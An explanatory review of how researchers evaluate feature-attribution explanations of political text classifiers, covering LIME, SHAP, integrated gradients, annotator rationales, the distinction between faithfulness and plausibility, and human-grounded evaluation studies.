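# Evaluating explanations of political text classifiers when no correct explanation is known

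## What does an explanation of a political text classifier claim, and what is there to check it against?

A political text classifier is a model that assigns a political label to a text, such as a speech, a manifesto paragraph or a news article. The label may be a party, a side of the left–right divide, a stance, a degree of populism or a media slant. Researchers train these models because there is far more political text than anyone can read. They often want to know why the model gave a text its label, either to catch a model that works for bad reasons or to learn something about the parties. An explanation method produces such a reason, usually as a feature attribution, which gives each word a score for its contribution to the output. Political datasets contain texts and labels but no reasons, so they provide no ground truth, meaning a correct explanation to check these scores against.

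### Labels and where they come from

Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026), in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, worked with 88,219 speeches from Austria's National Council between 1996 and 2018. They fine-tuned BERT, a neural language model already trained on general text, to output nine probabilities for each speech, one per party. Nobody had to read the speeches to label them, because the parliamentary metadata names each speaker's party. *Distant Reading of the German Coalition Deal* (2022) similarly labels manifesto paragraphs by the party that wrote them. Evkoski and Pollak (2023), in *XAI in Computational Linguistics*, took the political position that Wikipedia gives for each speaker's party and converted it into a "left" or "right" label for 2,974 Slovenian parliamentary speeches on migration.

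Other labels depend on a reader's judgment. *Classifying multilingual party manifestos* (2023) sorts text by topic, with classes such as "economy" and "social groups". For labels like these, or for populism and slant, someone has to decide what a passage is about or how it leans. That person may be an expert with a written coding scheme or a paid crowd worker with short instructions. The dataset usually records the label they chose but not the words that led them to it.

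A party label reliably identifies the speaker's party but is much weaker evidence of what the text contains. The Austrian classifier misclassified Ulrike Simma, a Social Democrat, and Sulollari and colleagues attribute the error to her past, because she had belonged to the green student party and had run for the Greens three years before she entered parliament. They also suspect that a single speech often contains too little to identify a party. Their model did poorly on single speeches but reached 88.6% accuracy when they averaged its outputs over each speaker and left out the tenth of members with the fewest speeches. If they are right, many speeches contain nothing that would justify their label, but an explanation method will still rank the words in each one.

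### How the methods score words

A classifier that chooses between Party A and Party B might give Party A a probability of 0.90 for the invented sentence "Madam Speaker, this government has also cut support for the unemployed." A feature attribution has to divide the credit for that probability among the sentence's eleven words.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME deletes words at random, leaving fragments such as "government cut support unemployed" or "Madam has also the", and records the model's probability for each. It weights each fragment by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original text and σ sets how fast the weight falls off, so fragments that keep more of the text count for more. It then fits a linear equation that uses a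 limited number of words. The coefficient of "unemployed" estimates how much the word's presence raises the probability for texts close to the original, and it gives no information about the word's role in other speeches. The equation has no terms for combinations of words, so if "cut" matters only next to "support", the coefficients will misrepresent that. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that for some predictions no faithful linear explanation may exist.

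SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Suppose someone reveals the words to the model one at a time and notes how far each new word moves the output. "Unemployed" may add a lot when it comes first and little once "cut support" is already there. The SHAP score is the average over all possible orders:

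φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of words, R runs over the M! orders, S is the set of words that precede word i in order R, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the words in S are known. Eleven words have 39,916,800 orders, so in practice software approximates the average. One way is to use a regression like LIME's, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to give Shapley values. The scores add up to the model's output for this text minus its average output, so if the average is 0.50, the eleven scores add up to 0.40.

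Gradient methods do look inside the model. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can miss a feature that matters. Their toy function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the whole rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline (for text, a vector of zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

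(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), where F is the model, x is the input text and x′ is the baseline.

All three methods compare the sentence with a version in which a word is missing, but they define "missing" differently. LIME deletes the word, SHAP averages over what might have stood in its place, and integrated gradients moves the numbers that represent it to zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them rely on assumptions of this sort. They argue that when two methods differ, the question of which is correct is "usually ill-posed".

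A small example from Sundararajan and colleagues supports them. A function returns the smaller of two inputs, so its output rises from 0 to 1 when the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole change to the first input, while the Shapley calculation gives each input half. The function is fully known, yet there is still no single right way to divide the credit. This argument covers only how to share credit among inputs that all affect the output. Whether the output depends on a given word at all is a simpler question that does have an answer.

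### Correct about what?

"The correct explanation" can mean three things for a political text. It can mean the facts that make the text partisan, such as the party's positions, whether it is in government or opposition, and how its members tend to speak. It can mean what a reader would point to as the reason for the text's label, usually recorded as a rationale (the words the reader marks). Or it can mean what the model used to classify the text.

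*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth for images, tables and time series. One concerns the process that produced the labels, and the other concerns the features that influence the model's prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. The distinction does not depend on the type of data, so it also applies to political text. Text researchers often check explanations against rationales, which are readers' annotations. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) says these annotations typically serve as ground truth explanations.

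A politician's name shows how the three can differ. Evkoski and Pollak's best Slovenian classifier was a linear support vector machine, which only adds up a fixed weight for each word or short phrase, so there is no doubt about what it used. The surname "grims" is one of the terms that count most towards "left". Branko Grims is a right-wing politician who strongly opposes immigration and is the most active member on the topic, and the left keeps naming him. An explanation that lists his surname is therefore correct about the model, but it is a poor account of what makes a speech left-wing. A speech that defends refugees is no less left-wing if it never mentions him, and his name will become a less useful cue when he leaves parliament. Most readers asked for the reason behind the label would presumably mark what the speaker argued about migrants, although someone who follows Slovenian politics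 closely might well guess the side from the name.

Ribeiro and colleagues give a clearer example from outside politics. They explained a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. LIME's explanation included "Posting", a word from the message headers. It occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Without the headers, the classifier learned the names of prolific posters instead. A classifier of parliamentary speeches could also learn to recognise individuals, since a few members do much of the talking. Sulollari and colleagues partly guard against this by putting all of a member's speeches in either the training data or the test data, so that memorising one member's style doesn't improve a model's test results. The model can still use the names of opponents.

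An explanation can also satisfy a reader and fit the model while misdescribing the speech. In preliminary experiments, Sulollari and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on word counts alone. It attributed social-democratic speeches that mentioned "immigration" to right-wing parties, even when the speaker favoured immigration. They found this by reading the errors, not with an explanation method. A highlight on "immigration" would accurately show what that model relied on, and many people would accept it as a reason for the label "right".

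The choice of target changes how one should compute a score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of the Shapley calculation. The interventional version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, and the observational version fills them in with values that usually go together with the known ones. In a model of loan defaults, changing the features ranked highest by the interventional scores lowered applicants' predicted risk much faster than changing those ranked highest by the observational scores. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the observational scores recovered more of the true genes. In a model of mortality, the observational scores also assigned importance to body mass index, which was not one of the model's inputs.

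None of this involved text, but the same choice arises for a party classifier. "Unemployed" and "benefits" tend to appear in the same speeches, and a model may rely on only one of them. A political scientist studying how the parties differ has reason to want both words in the explanation, while someone auditing the model wants only the one it used. Identifying that word requires access to the model, so *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates scores from data and predictions alone, can only be true to the data.

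### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can convince people of a prediction whether or not the prediction is correct and the explanation faithful. Resck and colleagues illustrate the difference between plausibility and faithfulness with two copies of a favourable film review, one highlighting the words anyone would expect and the other highlighting irrelevant words. Both explanations could be faithful if they came from different models.

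Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the cases with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. In political research, an analyst could mistake a plausible list of words for a faithful one and report that a classifier tracks welfare policy when it tracks forms of address. Plausibility can also influence small decisions. Evkoski and Pollak ranked words for their neural model by each word's largest SHAP value rather than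 its total, partly because this gave "more sensible results".

Faithfulness has a sharper definition than plausibility, but it cannot be measured directly. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the existing tests: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, and that the parts of an input contribute independently to the prediction. They do not endorse all of these, and the first seems weak for party labels. Two classifiers could agree on every speech in a test set even if one relied on policy words and the other on polite stock phrases.

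They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model and must leave something out, so there will always be counterexamples. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Measuring this is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes the available measures as proxies whose results can change with the task and the model. It also applies the distinction to self-explanations, which are the reasons a language model generates in words for its own answer.

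### Two lists for one sentence

Suppose that two explanation methods rank the words of the invented sentence.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | unemployed | cut | support | government |
| Method 2 | also | unemployed | Speaker | cut |

Most people will prefer Method 1 because its list reads like a summary of an opposition speech about welfare, but that preference measures only plausibility. Real classifiers also rely on the kind of words Method 2 lists. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) trained a logistic regression, another model whose weights can be read directly, to tell Swedish Social Democrats from Moderates. The predictive words included both "arbetslösa" (unemployed) and "också" (also). The researchers point out that "also" may not be an accident of the data, since differences in how often a group uses such a word can reflect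 real patterns of speech, even though a human reader would learn little from them. Method 2's list could therefore be correct about the model and partly reflect how the parties actually speak.

The dataset cannot show which list of words is the correct explanation, because one can build a model that fits either list. Suppose the first model gives "unemployed" a weight of 0.9, "cut" 0.6, "support" 0.4, "government" 0.3 and every other word zero. The weights sum to 2.2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.90. If the second model gives the same four weights to "also", "unemployed", "Speaker" and "cut", it also outputs 0.90. The sentence, label and prediction are the same in both cases, but each list is the correct explanation of a different model.

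Removing "also" from the input would distinguish the two models, since the first would stay at 0.90 and the second would drop to 0.79. But the test is this clear only because both models simply add up weights. In a fine-tuned BERT, the effect of one word depends on the others, and a sentence with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data. If the probability then falls, the word may have mattered, or the model may have reacted to the damage to the sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues had this problem when they looked for a way to test their own method. Every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the side effects of altering the input from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. When "also" comes first on a list, the list therefore doesn't show whether the oddity comes from the classifier or the method.

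## Can annotators supply the correct explanation?

Datasets of political text leave out the reasons for their labels, but researchers can ask annotators to supply them. An annotator reads a text, chooses or receives a label, and marks the words that justify it, called a rationale. An explanation method then scores well if it ranks the marked words highly. This score measures agreement with an annotator, and two annotators may give different reasons for assigning the same label to a speech.

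### Collecting rationales

Most rationale datasets give annotators the correct label and ask them to find the evidence for it. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let annotators choose the label themselves, because people often make mistakes when they explain someone else's choice. Both procedures have problems when the label is a political party. Annotators who are told that a speech came from a Social Democrat will look for something social-democratic in it, even if the speaker only thanked a committee for its work. If they have to guess the party instead, they may guess wrong and then mark evidence for the wrong label.

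The instructions given to annotators also differ. For reviews, Jakobsen and colleagues asked for all the words that show evidence for the chosen label. For common-sense questions, they asked annotators to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, asked for the smallest set of words that conveys the moral meaning of a comment. Under different instructions, annotators can mark different words even if they agree about the sentence. In the invented sentence "Madam Speaker, this government has also cut support for the unemployed", an annotator asked for all the evidence might mark "cut support for the unemployed", while one asked for the smallest set might mark only "cut" and "unemployed".

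For some labels, annotators have nothing in the text to mark. Jakobsen and colleagues dropped reviews with a neutral label because they considered a rationale for neutrality ill-defined. "Not populist" and "unbiased" raise the same problem, since these labels apply when populism or bias is absent.

### Scoring an explanation against a rationale

The most common score is token F1. Precision (P) is the share of highlighted words that the annotator marked, and recall (R) is the share of marked words that the method highlighted. Token F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), and researchers average it over all texts. Because feature attributions give every word a score, researchers must first decide how many words count as highlighted. Jakobsen and colleagues multiplied the length of the text by the average share of words that annotators marked, which was about three in ten. For the eleven-word sentence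 this gives three or four words, so the example here assumes that each method highlights its four highest-scoring words.

A second score, overlap (intersection over union), is the number of words that both the method and the annotator picked divided by the number that either picked. Researchers often count a text as a match if the overlap is at least 0.5 and report the share of texts that match. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen word that the annotator picked higher than a randomly chosen word that the annotator did not pick, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

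Method 1 ranked "unemployed", "cut", "support" and "government" highest, and Method 2 ranked "also", "unemployed", "Speaker" and "cut" highest. The table compares both lists with the annotations of three possible annotators. The AUROC calculation treats all other words as scoring zero.

| Words marked | Token F1, Method 1 | Token F1, Method 2 | Overlap, Method 1 | Overlap, Method 2 | AUROC, Method 1 | AUROC, Method 2 |
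|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: "cut", "unemployed" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Annotator 2: "cut support for the unemployed" | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Annotator 3: "also cut" | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The methods tie on token F1 under annotator 1 because each highlights both marked words and two others. Annotator 2 also marked "support", which only Method 1 highlights, so Method 1 scores higher. Annotator 3's marks are less typical but not unreasonable, since "also" implies an accusation that the government had made other cuts before this one. Method 2 scores clearly higher against her marks.

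The choice of score also matters. AUROC breaks the tie under annotator 1, because Method 1 ranks the two marked words first and second, while Method 2 ranks them second and fourth. A cut-off of two words instead of four would also break it, giving Method 1 a token F1 of 1 and Method 2 a token F1 of 0.5. Jakobsen and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement scores depend on how they turn continuous scores into a set of highlighted words.

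Token F1 also has no fixed chance level. Four words picked at random from the sentence would score 0.24 on average against annotator 1 but 0.40 against annotator 2, who marked more words. Method 2's score of 0.44 is therefore hardly better than a random pick, which is consistent with its AUROC of 0.50.

### Words that experts marked as biased

BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts) is a dataset of 3,700 sentences from 14 US news outlets in which experts judged whether each sentence was biased and marked the words responsible. According to *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022), eight experts annotated 1,700 sentences and five annotated the other 2,000. They were experts only in a modest sense, since *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as trained people with backgrounds in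 data science, psychology and intercultural communication. An earlier dataset, MBIC, used crowd workers. Timo Spinde, who worked on both datasets, concludes in *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021) that crowd workers struggle with the concept of media bias even with detailed instructions.

The experts still disagreed a lot. Their agreement on the bias label, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.40, which Spinde reports is higher than in existing datasets. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so the experts disagreed 60% as often as they would have by chance. *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (2024) counts 1,810 biased and 1,863 unbiased sentences after dropping those without agreement, so the final labels are almost evenly split.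 If the individual judgments were split about evenly too, two experts would disagree on roughly three sentences in ten. This estimate covers only the label, and two experts who both call a sentence biased may still mark different words.

The annotators marked very few words. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who used the marks to compare explanation methods, counted an average of 1.72 marked tokens (roughly, words) per biased sentence, in sentences that average about 31 tokens. Their balanced subset has 1,381 biased sentences, about a quarter fewer than the full dataset, so the average for the full dataset could be somewhat different.

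Scores are unstable when annotators mark so few words. Suppose an expert marks one word in a 31-word sentence and a method ranks it second. If the method may highlight only one word, its token F1 is 0, yet its AUROC is 0.97, because the marked word outranks 29 of the 30 others. The chance level also depends on how many words annotators mark. Highlighting the same share of words as the annotators, but at random, would give a token F1 of about 0.06 on BABE, where annotators mark 6% of words, and about 0.30 on the reviews that Jakobsen and colleagues used. A token F1 of 0.30 could therefore be a good result on BABE but no better than chance on the reviews.

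Annotators can record a loaded adjective by marking one or two words, but this is a poor way to record that a sentence quotes only one side of a dispute. An explanation that matched BABE's marks perfectly would therefore still miss some of the reasons readers find news biased.

### Whether different readers mark the same words

Jakobsen and colleagues collected rationales from 744 crowd workers in six groups, one for each combination of two age groups (under 36 and over 37) and three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and White). Because the groups were demographic, the study could answer questions about demographic differences but not political ones. The texts were 480 customer reviews, 263 excerpts from film reviews and 500 common-sense questions. For each text, one person from each group chose a label and marked words as the rationale.

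All six agreed on the label for only 522 of the 1,243 texts. The researchers compared the marked words only on these texts, since people who choose different labels can be expected to mark different words. White annotators' marks were on average the most similar to everyone else's, and young Black annotators' marks were the least similar on the two sets of reviews. People can also reach the same answer for different reasons. For example, when asked one of the questions, where one would find people standing in a line outside, annotators might agree on "bus depot", with one relying on "people standing" and another on "a line outside".

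Because only one person from each group annotated each text, the study can't show how much two members of the same group would have differed. Some of the disagreement surely reflects differences between individuals rather than groups. Still, the averages give reason to doubt that any one person's marks can represent everyone's.

The researchers then explained 16 neural classifiers with two methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the model's output back through the network and divides it among the words, and attention rollout estimates how information flows from each word through the layers. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the average token F1 between models and annotators was 0.29. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. On the reviews, the models' explanations mostly matched older annotators better, but among White annotators of film reviews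 they matched the younger ones better. Larger models were generally more accurate, but in most comparisons their explanations matched the annotators less.

These numbers are weak evidence that the models were right for the same reasons as any of the annotators. The annotators marked about 30% of the words and the methods highlighted the same share, so random highlighting would also have scored about 0.3. The gap between groups also needs caution because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of six averages, which would be above zero even if the groups didn't differ. The 16 models are not independent checks because the researchers compared all of them with the same marks. The result is a reason to be wary of using a single annotator for political text, but the size of the gap does not carry over.

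### Annotators' politics

Annotators of political text may mark words according to their own politics. A government supporter might mark "cut" as a loaded word for a reform, while an opponent might read it as a plain description and mark nothing. Some of the closest evidence is about disagreement over labels rather than over which words to mark.

In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) trained a language model to predict how much annotators would disagree about texts from five datasets on subjects such as offensiveness and social norms. Its predictions improved when it also received the annotators' demographic information. One example is a post that presents abortion, contraceptives and feminism as parts of a plan to lower the population. Two liberal women judged it inoffensive and a moderately liberal woman judged it offensive. This is only one post, but it shows that people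 on the same side of politics can disagree about political content.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied when a split among annotators over toxicity and hate speech labels can be attributed to a group. In two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some comments remained polarised however the annotators were grouped. Gender and race consistently explained part of the polarisation across datasets, and differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious people. They estimate that reliable attribution takes up to 20 annotators per comment. BABE has five or eight per sentence, so by this standard it would have too few to show whether politics explains the experts' disagreements, even if their views were fully known. This estimate is for labels, and marked words may need a different number of annotators.

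Vargas and colleagues come closer, because their texts are political and their annotators marked words. They used 7,000 Instagram comments on posts by six Brazilian politicians, balanced between left and right. Two annotators, one liberal and one conservative, assigned each comment up to three moral categories and marked the words that supported each category as its rationale. One comment asks whether someone is celebrating the death of millions of Jews, then calls that person stupid and disgusting. The question is the rationale for a violation of authority, "disgusting" for a violation of purity, and "stupid" for harm. Both annotators also completed a survey of their political ideology, moral values and personality.

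The two annotators agreed well on the first moral category, with a weighted kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, and less well on the second and third, with 0.67 and 0.61. They shared no moral category on 306 of the 3,500 hateful comments. The kappas are hard to interpret because the weights give partial credit for neighbouring categories, and moral categories have no natural order. They also measure agreement only on the categories, not on the words.

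The dataset is therefore weak evidence that a liberal and a conservative can apply the same moral categories, and no evidence that they give the same reasons. Comparing the words they marked would help somewhat, but one annotator is white and the other Black, they come from different regions, and there is only one person on each side. Any difference could reflect race, region or the individual rather than politics. Vargas and colleagues used the first annotator's rationales as ground truth in their own experiments, so a model's explanation would score well by matching that one person, whatever the second annotator had marked.

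### Whether the marked words are enough for a model

Suppose that everyone did agree on a rationale. A model might still need other words to reach its prediction. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this by showing models only the words that people had marked, and then only the words they had not marked. They computed two scores:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(marked words only))

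comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without marked words))

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the label it predicts for the full text. A rationale is sufficient if the marked words alone preserve p, and comprehensive if removing them lowers p.

The sufficiency of an annotator's rationale depends on the model. The two simple models both gave the invented sentence a probability of 0.90. With only annotator 1's words, "cut" and "unemployed", the first model outputs 0.82, and the second, which relies most on "also", outputs 0.71. The rationale's sufficiency is therefore 0.92 for the first model and 0.81 for the second.

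Even 0.81 overstates the rationale's sufficiency. Both models output 0.50 when given no words, so an empty rationale would have a sufficiency of 0.60. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling, so that an empty rationale scores 0 and one that fully preserves the probability scores 1. Rescaling lowers 0.81 to 0.53 and the other value to 0.79.

Their six datasets, none of them political, covered personal attacks on Wikipedia, film reviews (two datasets), reading comprehension, fact-checking and logical relations between sentences. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained on more data, was the most accurate of their four models. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest. Comprehensiveness, by contrast, was higher for the stronger models, but it reached only 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa.

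Some failures occurred because annotators marked too little. In a fact-checking example about the release year of an album, they left out the album's title, and sufficiency fell to 0.005. They marked only one of two insults in a Wikipedia comment, and removing it changed the probability by only 0.001 because the other was still there. The same could easily happen in a long parliamentary speech that attacks the government ten times. Other failures came from the test. RoBERTa predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment had a sufficiency of 0.97.

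Marked words can have low sufficiency and still contain the information needed to classify a text. On the reading comprehension data, RoBERTa's accuracy rose when it saw only the marked sentences, although their sufficiency was 0.85. Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on marked words alone, so that its training data included such fragments. On four of the six datasets, the model did better on marked words than on full texts, either with this training or without it.

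When a model is trained on marked words, however, the amount of marking can help reveal the correct label. In the data on logical relations, annotators marked close to 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other and 16% when the two were unrelated. Carton and colleagues think this imbalance probably contributed to the unusual results on that dataset. The problem would be far worse with BABE, because experts marked words only in biased sentences. A model trained on the marked words could label nearly every sentence correctly by checking whether any words were marked.

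Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers should not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. The exact scores are unlikely to carry over to party labels, but the underlying problem applies to any subject, because people mark the text that would convince a reader, and a model may need more text or different text.

### Faithful reasons and acceptable reasons

Annotators usually mark words without seeing the model, so their marks cannot depend on how it works. In the example, Method 1 scores better against annotator 2's rationale whichever of the two simple models made the prediction. If the second model made it, a researcher who picked the method with the better score would choose an explanation that hides the model's reliance on "also" and "Speaker". Even a perfect match with a rationale is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

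A poor match is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may rely on words that people wouldn't accept, or the explanation method may have misidentified the words the model relies on. Jakobsen and colleagues treat their scores as measuring both plausibility and how far models are right for the right reasons. The scores can measure the second only if the explanation method is faithful. They note that the two methods they used often produce uncorrelated scores, so it is hard to attribute a low score to the model.

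Annotators' rationales become more useful once a researcher knows from another source what the model used. The researcher can then compare the two to judge whether what the model relies on is acceptable, without having to judge an explanation. For example, the weights of the Slovenian classifier show that it relies on the surname "grims". If annotators never mark the name, the researcher has grounds to remove names from the training data.

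Resck and colleagues use rationales to change what a model relies on. They add a second training objective that rewards the model for a high output for the correct class when it sees only the words annotators marked, and for a low output when it sees random words from the same text. The objective doesn't use the explanation method, because they don't want the model to learn to manipulate it. On hate speech, tweets and film reviews, explanations matched rationales much better after this training, usually with little loss of accuracy. We can conclude that the models' reasons also changed only if we trust the explanation method, and Resck and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes it is faithful.

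They also assume that whoever trains the model knows what a valid explanation looks like. That is reasonable for a film review, where most people would mark "great movie", but much less clear for a party label. Hardly any annotator would mark "också" (also), which helped the Swedish classifier tell two parties apart. Training the model to ignore it would produce explanations that readers find sensible, but a political scientist might learn less from them about how the parties speak. A newsroom that has to explain to its journalists why a tool flagged their sentences might reasonably prefer that model.

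## What do people's judgements of an explanation measure?

Researchers can show people a finished explanation and ask them to judge or use it, instead of asking them to mark words. They do this in four ways, three of which let them score people's answers as right or wrong.

| Design | What people do | What their answers are marked against | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or preference | Say how good an explanation is, or pick a favourite | Nothing | People find the explanation convincing |
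| Forward prediction | Predict the model's output for a text | The model's actual output | People have learned how the model behaves |
| Choosing a model | Pick the better of two models from their explanations | The models' accuracy on test data | The explanations expose a weak model |
| Assisted decision | Label a text with the model's help | The correct label | The help improves people's labels |

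None of these answer keys is the correct explanation. The last design also needs a correct label, and for populism or slant that label is somebody's judgement.

Ratings are the easiest judgements to collect, but they measure only plausibility, even if the question is about how the model reached its prediction. Most people would rate Method 1's list for the invented sentence above Method 2's, whichever of the two simple models made the prediction.

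### Three tasks for nine methods

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compared nine methods on tasks with known correct answers. The methods explained convolutional neural networks, which detect informative phrases of two to four words. The networks labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics.

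Two of the nine methods picked words or phrases at random. The others were LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT (each in a word version and a phrase version), Grad-CAM-Text, and a method that extracts phrases from decision trees trained to imitate the network. DeepLIFT works like layer-wise relevance propagation but passes back the difference between the model's output and its output for an empty input. Grad-CAM-Text scores phrases by their gradients.

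Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. Three crowd workers answered each question about reviews, and one graduate or postgraduate student answered each question about abstracts. The method gained 1 point for a confident correct answer and 0.5 for an unconfident one, and lost the same amounts for wrong answers.

In the first task, participants compared two models. The researchers had trained a second, worse network for each dataset. On reviews, the two networks had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.81. Participants saw a text that both networks put in the same class, with each network's three strongest pieces of evidence highlighted. They then said which network seemed more reasonable, or that they had no preference.

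The second task is close to forward prediction, but participants guessed the class from only the three strongest pieces of evidence for a prediction, without seeing the text. The good network had made each of these predictions with over 90% confidence. The method scored well if participants guessed the class the network had predicted, even when the network was wrong.

In the third task, an assisted decision, participants guessed the true class of a text that the network had classified with less than 70% confidence. They saw the network's prediction, its probabilities, and three pieces of evidence for the predicted class and three against, but again not the text itself.

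| Method | Task 1, reviews | Task 1, abstracts | Task 2, reviews | Task 2, abstracts | Task 3, reviews | Task 3, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
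| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

No method was good at exposing the worse network. On reviews, Grad-CAM-Text had the highest score but was not significantly better than random highlighting, and the three workers who answered each question barely agreed. On abstracts, the phrase versions of relevance propagation and DeepLIFT helped somewhat when both networks were right, with scores of 0.24 and 0.22. People also responded to features unrelated to the network's quality. They tended to prefer the explanation with more highlighted fragments, and some penalised highlights that ran awkwardly across a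 full stop.

LIME was clearly best at the second task. It still scored 0.64 on misclassified texts in both datasets, so the words it selected usually led people to the network's mistaken label. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT gave acceptable evidence only when the network was right.

Relevance propagation on phrases was the most consistent method in the third task, although its scores were low. A person who confidently followed every prediction would have scored 0, because half the predictions were wrong. Every method had a negative score on the misclassified texts, so none reliably helped people correct the network. In one success, the network gave physics a probability of 0.48 and computer science only 0.07. The explanation helped because the phrases it offered as evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", which a participant recognised as computer science.

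The results concern reviews and abstracts, and the ranking may well differ for speeches. The tasks would also reward different things in political text. People who see only "unemployed", "cut", "support" and "government" have a fair chance of guessing a left-wing opposition party, but a list that includes "also" and "Speaker" would help them less. Method 1 would therefore probably do best on the second task even if the model relied mostly on "also". In the first task, the more accurate model might look less reasonable. A Slovenian classifier that uses the surname "grims" may be more accurate than one that ignores it, yet a reader could sensibly prefer the one that ignores it.

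### Forward prediction with text

Participants can do well at forward prediction without learning anything from the explanations. If they see an explanation of the same text whose output they must predict, it may reveal the answer. LIME, for example, displays a predicted probability. If the model is usually right, participants can also score well by working out the correct label themselves.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to rule out both shortcuts. Participants first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, and predicted its outputs for new texts. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions for the same new texts. Any gain in accuracy should come from the explanations, though practice could account for some of it. The model was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the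 other half, so predicting the true label every time would be correct only 50% of the time.

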